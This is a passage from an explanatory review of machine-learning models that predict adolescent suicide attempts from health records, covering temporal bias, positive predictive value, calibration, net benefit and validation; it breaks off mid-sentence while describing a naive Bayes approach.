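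The relevant AUC for a clinic is the one measured on patients like its own. A hospital that wants to score every teenage patient can use the AUC from the comparison with general patients. That figure doesn't apply to a psychiatric clinic, because almost everyone it sees has a mental health diagnosis, which makes it harder to distinguish the patients who will attempt suicide from the rest.

Penfold and colleagues included only visits related to mental health, which made prediction harder than in Walsh and colleagues' study. Their AUC after specialist visits was about 0.80, compared with 0.97 in Walsh and colleagues' study. After primary care visits, the AUC was 0.842 for a model fitted only to adolescents and 0.850 and 0.855 for two versions of a model for all ages. These values may be higher than those after specialist visits because primary care patients range more widely from mild to severe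 illness.

Assembling comparison groups also makes the base rate of suicide attempts artificial. Adolescents who had attempted suicide made up 66% of the patients in the comparison with other self-injury, 12% in the comparison with depressed patients and 4% in the comparison with general patients. A model fitted to one of these datasets gives risks that reflect the proportion of attempts in it. Walsh and colleagues recalibrated their models, converting scores into risks that match the observed rates, and report that this improved performance up to ninefold. Those rates came from the research data, so a clinic would have to recalibrate the models to its own.

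### Counting back from the attempt

Su and colleagues set each patient's end point as the date of the first suicide attempt or, for patients who made no attempt, the last recorded visit. They count the prediction window back from that point, so the window is a minimum gap before the attempt.

Su and colleagues' windows set no upper limit on when the attempt happens, so they are not follow-up periods. But *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, describes the shorter windows as "three-month risk" and compares them with 12-month predictions. Su and colleagues also conclude from the good results at short windows that it is possible to detect short-term risk.

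| Window in days | Patients with an attempt | Patients without | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 41,541 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 177 | 19,351 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 149 | 16,002 | 0.85 |
| 180 | 114 | 12,452 | 0.86 |
| 365 | 60 | 8,306 | 0.81 |

The AUC barely changes between 7 and 180 days, which suggests that the models rely mostly on information recorded long before the attempt. Su and colleagues attribute the drop at 365 days partly to a lack of information, since few patients had much in their records from more than a year earlier.

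Moving from the 0-day to the 7-day window removes more than half of the patients without an attempt, but only 3 of the 180 with one. The removed patients had no record from a week or more before their last visit, so most of them had probably come to the hospital only once. Every patient with an attempt had at least two visits, because the researchers excluded anyone whose first recorded visit was for an attempt. In the 0-day model, a nearly empty record is therefore a sign that the patient belongs to the group without attempts. This pattern results from how the researchers assembled the data, and is little help in judging a teenager's risk on a first visit.

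Another problem with the 0-day window is that its data could include entries made on the day of the attempt. If so, the model partly detects attempts instead of predicting them. Any such entries don't appear to have helped much, since the model's AUC was 0.84, slightly below that of the 7-day model.

A clinic cannot reproduce these cutoff dates. When a 15-year-old comes in, nobody knows whether or when the patient will attempt suicide, so nobody can cut off the record 60 days before an attempt. Nobody knows whether this visit will be the patient's last, either. The clinic can only use everything recorded so far, which is not how the researchers selected the training data.

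In a case-control study, researchers compare the earlier records of people who had the outcome (the cases) and people who did not (the controls). If they choose the look-back dates by counting from the outcome, they see the cases at a time when warning signs are unusually common. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) call the resulting error temporal bias.

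As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of adolescents who attempt suicide start a new psychiatric drug in the two months before the attempt, and 10% start one in any other two-month period, the same share as among other patients. A researcher who examines the two months before each attempt will find new drugs six times as often among these adolescents as among other patients. But a clinic that wants to predict attempts over two years sees its patients at arbitrary times, and only one two-month period in twelve is the last before the attempt. The clinic will find a recent new drug in about 14% of the patients who go on to attempt suicide and 10% of the others.

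Yuan and colleagues tested the effect on a predictable outcome, childbirth. From 2015 insurance claims, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 women of similar age and location who did not. One set of models used a month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women. These models performed very well on data selected in the same way, but far worse when the researchers applied them to January claims to predict births over the rest of the year. Many women who gave birth in the autumn were not yet pregnant in January, and the models predicted with high confidence that they would not give birth. Models trained on January claims did better on this realistic task, but not as well as the first models had done on data selected like their training data.

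Yuan and colleagues chose pregnancy because it is an extreme case, in which the claims change abruptly. Suicide risk has no clear beginning, so the loss could be much smaller. Facts that never change cannot cause temporal bias, and those that change slowly can cause only a little.

Sheu and colleagues list Walsh and colleagues' study among the case-control designs open to this bias. They do not list Su and colleagues' study, but the same objection applies because it also counts back from the attempt. Neither study's AUCs show how large the bias is. Walsh and colleagues' results differed little between 720 days and 7 days before an attempt, which suggests that very recent events contributed little. But even the 720-day point is set by counting back from the attempt, so no clinic could choose it in advance.

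One way to avoid this bias is to choose the prediction date without using the outcome. Sheu and colleagues picked one random visit per patient, which they call a landmark, used only the data up to that visit and followed the patient forward for 6, 12 or 18 months. Among 1,210,225 general outpatients aged 15 to 85, with a mean age of 50, their main model had an AUC of at least 0.90. A correctly dated model can thus have a high AUC, though this AUC was also raised by an easy comparison group, since most general outpatients have no psychiatric history. Penfold and colleagues avoided the bias by predicting forward from every visit.

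### Which predictors recur

Similar predictors appear in every model. In Su and colleagues' study, the most frequent predictors were a depressive episode, a code for emotional symptoms, and sex, followed by age and two antidepressants. Penfold and colleagues' adolescent model for mental health visits gave the largest weights to a drug abuse diagnosis, a recent antipsychotic prescription, a suicide attempt in the past three months, a recent antidepressant prescription, and an eating disorder. In Stockholm, the seven best single predictors included sex, age, a psychiatric admission, an earlier attempt, and a prescription for a mood stabilizer. Aseltine (2025) notes that published algorithms have confirmed the importance of well-known clinical risk factors.

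These results don't show that the predictors cause suicide attempts. Doctors prescribe antidepressants to patients who are already depressed, so a prescription can signal high risk even if the drug lowers it. A doctor who stopped the prescription to improve the score might put the patient in more danger. Urine cultures were also among Su and colleagues' more important predictors, even though a urine test is unlikely to cause an attempt.

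Some predictors reflect how clinics work. In Penfold and colleagues' model for primary care, one of the largest weights is on an indicator for girls who did not complete the PHQ-9 at the visit. The paper does not establish why. If a health system began giving the questionnaire to every patient, this indicator would be zero for everyone and would no longer help the model make predictions.

A predictor's name can be misleading. When Penfold and colleagues refitted the all-ages model to adolescents, the top predictor for mental health visits was "dementia". That category covers physiological brain disorders in general, including the aftereffects of concussion, which a 15-year-old is much more likely to have than dementia.

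The lists of selected predictors are also less stable than they look. When two predictors carry nearly the same information, the lasso may keep only one, and a slightly different sample could change which one. For mental health visits, Penfold and colleagues' refitted model used 94 predictors and their new model used 53, but the AUCs were nearly identical (0.794 and 0.795).

### Whether complex models do better

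Walsh and colleagues found that random forests outperformed logistic regression in every comparison. Later studies give less reason to prefer complex models.

In the largest test, *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) used 25.8 million mental health visits by 3.1 million people aged 11 and over, from the same seven health systems as Penfold and colleagues. Patients aged 11 to 17 made about 11% of the specialist visits and 6% of the visits to general medical providers. They compared an earlier logistic regression that had about 100 predictors with models that had about 1,500 predictors describing in detail the timing, frequency and rate of past diagnoses, prescriptions and visits.

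| Model | AUC, specialist visits | AUC, general medical visits |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier logistic regression, about 100 predictors | 0.848 | 0.839 |
| Lasso logistic regression, detailed predictors | 0.850 | 0.839 |
| Random forest, detailed predictors | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| Neural network, detailed predictors | 0.853 | 0.840 |
| Average of the three detailed models | 0.858 | 0.847 |

The outcome in the table is a suicide attempt within 90 days. Averaging the three detailed models gave the best result, but it beat the simple model by only 0.010 for specialist visits and 0.008 for general medical visits. The comparison slightly favors the simple model, because the test data included some visits that were used to build it and that the researchers could not remove.

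The average of the three was better calibrated for the highest scores. For the 1% of specialist visits with the highest scores, the simple model predicted a risk of 14.9%, but the observed rate was 10.4%. The combined model predicted 12.3%, and the observed rate was 11.1%. The difference could matter to a clinic that shows doctors the predicted risk, but it matters much less if the clinic only flags the highest scores. Recalibration might correct the simple model anyway.

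The results for adolescents alone are similar but come from much less data. In O'Reilly and colleagues' study, a random forest with 209 predictors had an AUC of 0.80 (95% confidence interval, 0.74 to 0.86). A logistic regression with seven predictors also reached 0.80 (0.75 to 0.85). The predictors came from national registers and included family income, parents' criminal convictions and neighborhood deprivation, which hospital records rarely contain. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few events to detect a difference between the methods, so the equal AUCs do not prove that the methods are equally good.

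*Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents* (Jankowsky, Steger and Schroeders, 2023) helps explain the disagreement, although it used survey answers from 7,347 17-year-olds rather than health records. It compared ordinary logistic regression with elastic net regression, which adds a penalty to limit overfitting, and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Elastic net and gradient boosting performed about equally well, and both outperformed ordinary logistic regression, so limiting overfitting seems to have mattered more in this case than modeling complicated interactions.

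Complex models can predict worse than simple ones when the data include very few suicide attempts. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026) describes models fitted to clinical and psychosocial data on 602 depressed patients aged 15 to 24 in China, 30 of whom attempted suicide within 30 days after treatment. An elastic net had an AUC of 0.811 on the test patients, while random forests and deep learning generalized poorly. Only 9 of the test patients had attempted suicide, so the exact figures are unreliable.

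The dates may also explain part of the advantage that Walsh and colleagues found for random forests. In Yuan and colleagues' childbirth experiment, a neural network did better than logistic regression on data counted back from the birth, but worse on the January claims. A flexible model can exploit artificial differences between cases and controls more fully, so its performance can fall further in practice. It is unknown whether this happened in Walsh and colleagues' study, but the possibility is a reason not to choose a complex model just because it did better on data dated from the outcome.

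## Working out how many alerts would be right

The share of a clinic's alerts that would be right depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, and on how common suicide attempts are among the clinic's patients. It cannot be calculated from an AUC of 0.84 alone.

### Positive predictive value

Suppose a share $\pi$ of patients will attempt suicide. A model with sensitivity $Se$ correctly flags a share $Se \times \pi$ of all patients. If its specificity is $Sp$, it wrongly flags a further share $(1-Sp)(1-\pi)$. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

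$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

The 0-day model of Su and colleagues had a sensitivity of 65% at a specificity of 90%. If those rates held for all 41,721 of their patients, the model would flag 117 of the 180 who attempted suicide (180 × 0.65) and miss the other 63. It would also flag 4,154 of the 41,541 who did not (41,541 × 0.10). Of the 4,271 alerts, 117 would be right, which is a PPV of 2.7%, or about one alert in 37.

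These counts are scaled up from small test sets and depend on cutoff dates that no clinic could reproduce. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 167 models in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, consider such models impossible to use in practice for that reason. But the arithmetic is the same for any model. The next table keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only how common the outcome is.

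| | Attempts in Su and colleagues' data | An outcome ten times as common | An outcome as rare as suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.43% | 4.3% | about 0.01% |
| Patients with the outcome | 180 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Correct alerts | 117 | 1,170 | about 3 |
| Missed patients | 63 | 630 | about 1 |
| False alerts | 4,154 | 3,992 | 4,172 |
| PPV | 2.7% | 22.7% | 0.06% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because most patients in all three cases do not have the outcome. The number of correct alerts rises and falls with the number of patients who have it. The last column uses the yearly suicide rate at ages 15 to 19 and assumes that a model could predict deaths as accurately as attempts. Researchers can rarely test that assumption in adolescents, and Penfold and colleagues had too few deaths to model separately.

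The formula is easier to use when written in odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{Se}{1-Sp} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

An alert from Su and colleagues' model multiplies the odds of an attempt by 0.65/0.10, or 6.5. The odds are 1 to 231 for an average patient and about 1 to 36 for a flagged one, so even a flagged patient will probably not attempt suicide.

With this version, a reader can work out what a published PPV would be at a more realistic base rate. Walsh and colleagues reported a PPV of 79% in adults, but 63% of the people in their data had attempted suicide, so flagging everyone would have given a PPV of 63%. A flag from the model multiplied the odds of an attempt by about 2.2. At a base rate of 1%, the same multiplier gives a PPV of about 2.2%. The true figure could be higher, because the study compared people who had attempted suicide with patients who had other self-injuries,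 and ordinary patients are easier to tell apart from people who attempt suicide.

A higher base rate can also raise the PPV when the model is no better. Su and colleagues report a PPV of 3% for their 0-day model and 6% for their 7-day model, although the 7-day model had a lower sensitivity at the same specificity (60%). The PPV rose because the 7-day data left out more than half of the patients without an attempt, which doubled the base rate.

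Better sensitivity would raise the PPV very little. If the 0-day model had found all 180 patients at the same specificity, its PPV would still have been only 4.2%. At a sensitivity of 65%, it would need a specificity of 99.7% for half of its alerts to be right.

The Mental Elf does a similar calculation for a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a base rate of 1%, the model's PPV is 8%. A specificity of 99% would raise the PPV to 48%, so the commentary goes too far in concluding that no machine-learning technique can solve this problem. But existing models reach such a high specificity only by missing most of the patients who attempt suicide.

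### Why the AUC hides this

The AUC compares patients in pairs, so it is the same whether patients without the outcome outnumber those with it by two to one or by ten thousand to one, as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting suicide attempts and suicide deaths following outpatient visits*, developed the all-ages models that Penfold and colleagues later tested on adolescents. Their 2,960,929 patients were 13 or older, with a mean age of 46. For mental health visits, Simon and colleagues report an AUC of 0.851 for suicide attempts and 0.861 for suicide deaths. Of the patients with scores in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide, so the PPV was about twenty times lower for deaths even though the AUC was slightly higher.

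A precision-recall curve shows a model's precision (another name for PPV) at each level of recall (another name for sensitivity) as the threshold moves. A model that guesses at random has a precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, so the area under its precision-recall curve would be about 0.004 in Su and colleagues' data, while the area under its ROC curve would be 0.5. Because the area under a precision-recall curve depends on the base rate, it isn't comparable between populations with different base rates.

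AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve can favor different models. *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,944 people in Maryland who died by suicide (mean age 49) with several other groups, including 844,331 living people with commercial insurance claims. In the comparison with the insured group, logistic regression had a higher AUC than gradient-boosted trees (0.922 compared with 0.886) but a smaller area under the precision-recall curve (0.507 compared with 0.558).

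Kitchen and colleagues also report PPVs above 90%, which a clinic should not expect to match. They used a sample of the living population, which raised the base rate. They counted back from the date of death for people who had died but used random dates for the living. The data sources also seem to record different things. A code for suicidal thoughts or an attempt appears for 2.5% of living patients in the hospital data but 0.02% of living people in the claims data. A model can use such differences to tell the dead from the living without learning anything about suicide.

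### Choosing the threshold

In Penfold and colleagues' data, about 136 of every 10,000 mental health visits by 13- to 17-year-olds (1.36%) were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, although several visits can precede the same attempt. The table shows the results of applying their adolescent model's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 visits, along with the PPVs they report.

| Visits flagged | Correct alerts | Missed visits | False alerts | PPV |
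|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% | 12 | 124 | 89 | 11.4% |
| Highest 5% | 36 | 100 | 454 | 7.2% |
| Highest 10% | 57 | 79 | 937 | 5.6% |
| Highest 25% | 94 | 42 | 2,446 | 3.6% |
| Highest 50% | 122 | 14 | 4,932 | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold misses fewer of the visits that precede a suicide attempt, but it adds more and more false alerts for each additional correct one. Flagging the top 5% instead of the top 1% adds about 15 false alerts for each additional correct one, and going from the top 25% to the top 50% adds about 89. When Penfold and colleagues published their study in 2021, health systems that used the all-ages model for mental health visits displayed a flag only for the top 5%. In adolescents, that threshold flags about a quarter of the visits that precede an attempt.

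Penfold and colleagues acknowledge the low sensitivity but consider negative predictive value, the share of unflagged visits not followed by an attempt, more useful. It was 99% at the 5% threshold, but it would have been 98.6% if the model had flagged nobody, so the high figure mostly reflects how rare attempts are.

One way to compare thresholds is to give each type of error an explicit weight. Kitchen and colleagues did this with the F-beta score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

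$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P + R}$$

A $\beta$ below 1 favors precision, and a $\beta$ above 1 favors recall. The results below are for the gradient-boosted trees in the hospital data. The values themselves are probably too optimistic, but they show how the preferred threshold changes with $\beta$.

| People flagged | Recall | Precision | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
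| Highest 10% | 87% | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.592 |
| Highest 1% | 75% | 15.5% | 0.156 | 0.257 | 0.724 |
| Highest 0.1% | 47% | 96.1% | 0.951 | 0.629 | 0.469 |

Flagging the highest 0.1% gives the best score when precision counts at least as much as recall. When $\beta$ is 10, flagging the highest 1% is best. For a random forest fitted to the same data, it is best to flag the highest 10% when $\beta$ is 10, so the best threshold also depends on the model.

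Kitchen and colleagues describe $\beta = 10$ as valuing sensitivity ten times as much as precision. But when the formula is written in numbers of patients, one missed patient counts as much as $\beta^2 = 100$ false alerts. A clinic that chose $\beta = 10$ because it would accept ten false alerts to avoid missing one patient would be using the wrong weight.

### Calibration and balanced training data

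A clinic that wants to act on every predicted risk above 2% needs to know whether about 2% of patients with a predicted risk of 2% go on to have the outcome. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had checked this agreement, called calibration, for only 15 of the 167 models.

A common cause of poor calibration is balancing, in which researchers repeat patients with the outcome, as O'Reilly and colleagues did, or remove patients without it. If they keep only a share $r$ of the patients without an attempt, the model's predicted odds of an attempt will be too high by a factor of $1/r$.

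Su and colleagues did not balance their data, but their patient counts illustrate how large the effect can be. Equal groups would have required keeping only 180 of the 41,541 patients without an attempt, or one in 231. A patient with a true risk of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Balancing would raise those odds to 231 to 99, so the model would predict a risk of 70%.

The error would not change the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. Researchers who know $r$ can correct the error by multiplying the predicted odds by $r$. But of the 41 models in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review that used some form of balancing, only one was recalibrated to the original base rate. The review also cites studies in which balancing did not help a model rank patients, so balancing often damages calibration without improving the ranking.

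Case-control data cause the same problem. Walsh and colleagues recalibrated their adolescent models with isotonic regression, which sorts patients by score and replaces the scores with observed rates, constrained so that the rates never fall as the score rises.

Suppose a model predicts risks of 20%, 40% and 60% for three groups of equal size, but the observed rates are 2%, 1% and 6%. The first two rates are in the wrong order, so the method pools them. The recalibrated risks are 1.5%, 1.5% and 6%.

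The ninefold gain that Walsh and colleagues reported must be in how closely predicted risks matched observed rates, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two patients' predicted risks and so hardly changes the AUC. Recalibration therefore did not make the models much better at telling which adolescents would attempt suicide.

Calibration can also be imperfect when the training data have not been balanced. In Penfold and colleagues' model for adolescents' mental health visits, 17.6% of visits with scores in the top 0.5% preceded a suicide attempt in the data used to fit the model, compared with 13.6% in the validation data. A clinic that relied on the first figure would overstate the risk of these patients by almost a third. For the lower 90% of scores, the rates in the two datasets were nearly the same.

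### The dispute over low positive predictive values

Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 17 studies covering 64 models and more than 14 million participants. Most models classified at least 80% of people correctly, but for suicide deaths most had a PPV of 1% or less. They also simulated using such models in populations with realistic suicide rates and again found very low PPVs. They concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

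Other critics doubt that better models would help. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) cite a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They argue that later studies have had similar results, and that mental health services should try to give every patient adequate care instead of sorting patients by risk. Their proposal suits a psychiatric clinic better than a general children's hospital, where very few patients need mental health care.

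According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (2025), low positive predictive values led guideline writers in England, Australia and New Zealand to advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the evidence review behind the English advice included only two studies.

Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Suicide prediction models*, agree with much of the criticism, including that existing tools have "little clinical value" and may sometimes do more harm than good. But they argue that whether a better tool would be worth using depends on more than its sensitivity and PPV. It also depends on what the clinic does after an alert and how well that works. They would judge a tool by its net benefit for a specific decision.

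Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, add that a low PPV may be acceptable if the response is harmless and has other benefits, such as preventing accidental deaths. They concede that many false alerts can lead clinicians to ignore all alerts. Fazel helped develop one of the tools the article defends, but the argument does not depend on that tool.

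False alerts may also identify people who need help for other reasons. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* reports that most of its model's false positives had many strong risk factors. This is weak evidence that they needed help, because a model flags people for having the risk factors it uses.

Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, estimated how high the PPV has to be. They simulated US adults (mean age 49) who had a primary care doctor, and counted an intervention as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per added year of life in full health.

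| Response to an alert | Yearly health care cost | Assumed reduction in attempts | PPV needed for attempts | PPV needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The required PPVs assume a specificity of 95%. At that specificity, Su and colleagues' 0-day model had a PPV of 4%, well above both PPVs required for attempts. But Ross and colleagues' results apply to adults and depend on the assumed effects of the interventions. They included the cost of assessing each flagged patient, but no loss of well-being for people flagged by mistake. If false alerts cause distress, the required PPVs are higher.

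Prediction can be cost-effective even when its effect is small. In the simulation, the suicide rate started at 15.3 per 100,000 people a year. A model with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity lowered that rate by 0.5 with follow-up calls, or by 1.6 with therapy.

### Net benefit

To calculate net benefit, a clinic first decides on the lowest risk at which it would act, $p_t$. A clinic that would act at a risk of 2% is willing to respond to 49 patients who will not attempt suicide in order to reach one who will. Each false alert therefore costs 1/49 as much as a correct alert is worth. In general, with $TP$ correct alerts and $FP$ false alerts among $N$ patients,

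$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

For Su and colleagues' 0-day model at 90% specificity, the calculation is

$$\frac{117}{41{,}721} - \frac{4{,}154}{41{,}721} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.0008$$

This is equivalent to about 8 correct alerts per 10,000 patients with no false alerts. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. Flagging everyone would find all 180 patients but also raise 41,541 false alerts, giving a net benefit of −0.016. The model is therefore the best of the three options at a $p_t$ of 2%.

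The answer changes with $p_t$. If the response is costly or risky enough that the clinic would act only at a risk of 5% or more, each false alert subtracts 1/19 of the benefit of a correct one. The model's net benefit then falls to −0.002, so flagging nobody is better. If the response is so cheap and harmless that the clinic would offer it at a risk of 0.1%, offering it to everyone is better than using the model.

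Of the 37,450 patients the model does not flag, 63 (0.17%) attempt suicide. If $p_t$ is below 0.17%, the clinic should respond to unflagged patients too, and if it is above the PPV of 2.7%, the clinic should not respond even to flagged ones. At this threshold, the model is therefore useful only for responses with a $p_t$ between 0.17% and 2.7%.

PPV therefore still matters when a clinic uses net benefit, because alerts do more good than harm only if their PPV is above $p_t$. The low PPVs that Belsher and colleagues reported for deaths are a good reason not to let an alert trigger a response with serious risks, but a much weaker objection to a phone call, if the call does some good and no harm. A clinic could also use a higher threshold for a more demanding response. In Penfold and colleagues' data, flagging only the top 1% of mental health visits raised the PPV to 11.4% but missed 91% of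 the visits that preceded an attempt.

Researchers have seldom done these calculations. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found an assessment of clinical utility for only 7 of the 167 models they reviewed. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of an easily applicable prediction model*, Miché, Strippoli and colleagues (2024) used net benefit to judge a model of suicide attempts in 4,097 Swiss adults aged 36 to 86. They wrote that no earlier study had focused mainly on the clinical utility of predicting long-term attempt risk.

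## Testing the model on new patients and in other hospitals

A model's published sensitivity and specificity are useful to a clinic only if the model performs about as well on the clinic's own patients. Researchers can check this in several ways, each of which rules out a different explanation for a good result.

### From cross-validation to live records

| Test | Patients used for the test | Explanation it rules out |
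|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Each part of the training data in turn | The model memorized chance patterns |
| Held-out random sample | Patients set aside at the start | The researchers tried many models and picked a lucky one |
| Later period | Patients at the same hospital in later years | The model works only under the old conditions |
| Another hospital | Patients elsewhere | The model depends on one hospital's patients or habits |
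| Silent run | Current patients, using their records as they stand that day | The model needs data that arrive too late |

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the patients into k groups, usually five or ten, fits the model to all but one group, and tests it on the group left out. The researcher repeats this until the model has been tested on every group, then averages the results. This makes good use of scarce data, but results vary widely between groups when the groups are small. Carson and colleagues divided 58 of their psychiatric inpatients into five groups of 11 or 12. At the cutoff they chose, sensitivity ranged from 25% to 100% across the groups.

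Researchers also use cross-validation to choose among algorithms and settings. The combination that scores best usually does so partly by luck, so its score slightly overstates how well it will perform on new patients. A held-out sample avoids this problem if the researchers use it only once, after making all their choices.

The sample also has to contain enough attempts. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* had only 9 among its 181 held-out patients. A standard approximation gives the elastic net's AUC of 0.811 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.98, so the model could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

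Cross-validation and a random held-out sample are both forms of internal validation. The test patients saw the same doctors in the same years as the training patients, and the same staff coded their visits, so a model that relies on local habits will still do well. Testing on patients from later years is harder for the model, and external validation, which tests the unchanged model on patients from another place, is usually harder still. Researchers do not always use the term this way. Carson and colleagues call their test on 15 held-out patients "external validation", although all 15 came from the same psychiatric unit as the training patients.

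Even external validation normally uses completed records. On the day of a visit, a laboratory result may be pending, and the diagnosis codes may not appear until someone prepares the bill. In a silent run, the hospital's software scores current patients from the records available at the time, without showing anyone the scores, so they cannot change the outcomes. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened.

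### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model is fitted or tested using information it would not have about a new patient. This inflates the test results, often without anyone noticing.

This could easily have happened in Carson and colleagues' study. Their model classified each clinical note separately and flagged a patient if a large enough share of the patient's notes pointed to a suicide attempt. The team used cross-validation to set the cutoff at 20% of notes, which classified 7 of the 15 held-out patients correctly. A cutoff of 40% would have classified 11 correctly. If the team had compared cutoffs on the held-out patients and kept the best, it could have reported an accuracy of 73% instead of 47%, but the improvement might well not have held for another 15 patients. The team prevented another leak by letting the model use only medical terms that appeared in the training patients'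 notes.

Leakage can also occur when researchers screen predictors using all patients before setting some aside for testing, as Su and colleagues may have done, or when they split one patient's visits between the training and test data.

### What the pooled AUC of 0.84 means

The review by Liu and colleagues covers 42 studies with 104 models and about 1.4 million adolescents. For suicide attempts, it reports a pooled AUC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval, 0.83 to 0.86), a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%. Most of this evidence comes from internal validation. Only 5 of the 42 studies included external validation, while 35 used k-fold cross-validation and 2 used bootstrapping, which tests a model on random resamples of the data.

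None of those five appears to have tested a model built from hospital records. One of them developed a model for adolescents with allergic rhinitis from a South Korean survey with 299,468 responses and tested it on 833 participants in another national survey.

The confidence interval for the pooled AUC is too narrow because it treats all 24 models as separate evidence. Only nine studies predicted attempts alone, so several models must come from the same patients. One algorithm also has a reported AUC of 0.80, which lies outside its confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.89, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

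A bigger problem for a hospital is that the nine studies are mostly surveys and long-term cohort studies of young people in the community. Liu and colleagues list Walsh and colleagues' model under nonsuicidal self-injury, although it predicts suicide attempts, and Su and colleagues' model under attempts combined with suicidal thoughts. Penfold and colleagues' study is not among the 42. The pooled AUC for attempts therefore includes none of these three models built from health records, and it is not a reliable estimate of how well such a model would work in a hospital.

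Even if every study were categorized correctly, it would be difficult to average results across surveys, interviews and records. Surveys can include questions about hopelessness, bullying or suicidal thoughts, which may not appear in a health record. Survey studies usually identify suicide attempts from the adolescent's own report, while record studies use a code in the record. The comparison groups also differ, ranging from a whole school to the patients of a psychiatric clinic.

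The studies also differ in how long before the outcome they measured the predictors. Jankowsky and colleagues modeled suicide attempts reported at age 17. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.85 with predictors from the same survey wave and 0.76 with predictors from three years earlier. The outcome was any lifetime attempt, so some attempts may have happened before even the earlier survey. A pooled figure that includes such results combines prediction of future attempts with detection of past ones.

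The pooled result also doesn't show what share of alerts would be correct (the positive predictive value). With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%, about 23% of alerts would be correct at a base rate of 6%, the share of US high school students who reported a past-year attempt in CDC's 2025 survey. At the 0.43% base rate in Su and colleagues' hospital, 2% would be correct.

Liu and colleagues rated 92 of the 104 models at high risk of bias, 89 of them because of the statistical analysis. The most common faults were poor handling of predictor variables (78 models) and unsuitable sample sizes (62 models). These ratings are a reason to expect lower accuracy in new patients, but they do not measure how much lower. Liu and colleagues still call the models' performance promising, but warn that internal validation may have made it look too good.

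### A review of five studies that used health records

*Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* (2025) is closer to what a hospital needs because it includes only models built from health records. It covers the studies by Su, Penfold and Carson and their colleagues, a later study by Carson's group, and an Australian study of self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The models' AUCs range from 0.62 to 0.88. The review rates all five studies as having a high risk of bias in their analysis, mainly because they lack external validation and report too little about calibration. It also notes that nobody had tried any of the five models in live care.

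Several of its details conflict with the original papers.

| Detail | In the review | In the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| How Penfold and colleagues split their data | Earlier cases for training, later ones for testing | At random, 65% for training and 35% for validation |
| What they compared their model with | Existing clinical tools | An existing prediction model for all ages |
| Size of their sample | 256,823 visits | 256,823 adolescents with 1,417,880 visits |
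| Notes in Carson and colleagues' 2019 study | From the current hospital stay | From the year before admission |
| How that study tested its model | Ten-fold cross-validation | Five-fold cross-validation, then 15 held-out patients |

The error about the split matters because a test on later years would have shown whether the model kept working as conditions changed. A random split cannot show this because it puts visits from every year into both groups. The error about the comparison matters even more to a clinic. The review cites Penfold and colleagues as evidence that machine learning finds more high-risk adolescents than conventional screening, but they only compared prediction models with one another.

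The review also contradicts itself about external validation. It first says that none of the five models was externally validated, then says that Penfold and colleagues' model was. The first statement is correct, because the patients used to train and validate that model came from the same seven health systems.

These mistakes do not overturn the rating of high risk, but the same rating covers very different studies. Penfold and colleagues tested their model on 89,794 adolescents, while Carson and colleagues tested theirs on 15. A hospital comparing the two has to look at how many attempts were in the test data and how the researchers chose the test patients.

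### Refitting a model at each hospital

One way to use a model elsewhere is to share the method and let each hospital fit its own weights. Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2020) did this with 3,714,105 children and adults in five US health systems, in *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*. Of these, 39,162 (1.1%) had a code for a first suicide attempt.

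The team used a naive Bayes classifier, which gives every fact in the record its own number of points and adds them up:

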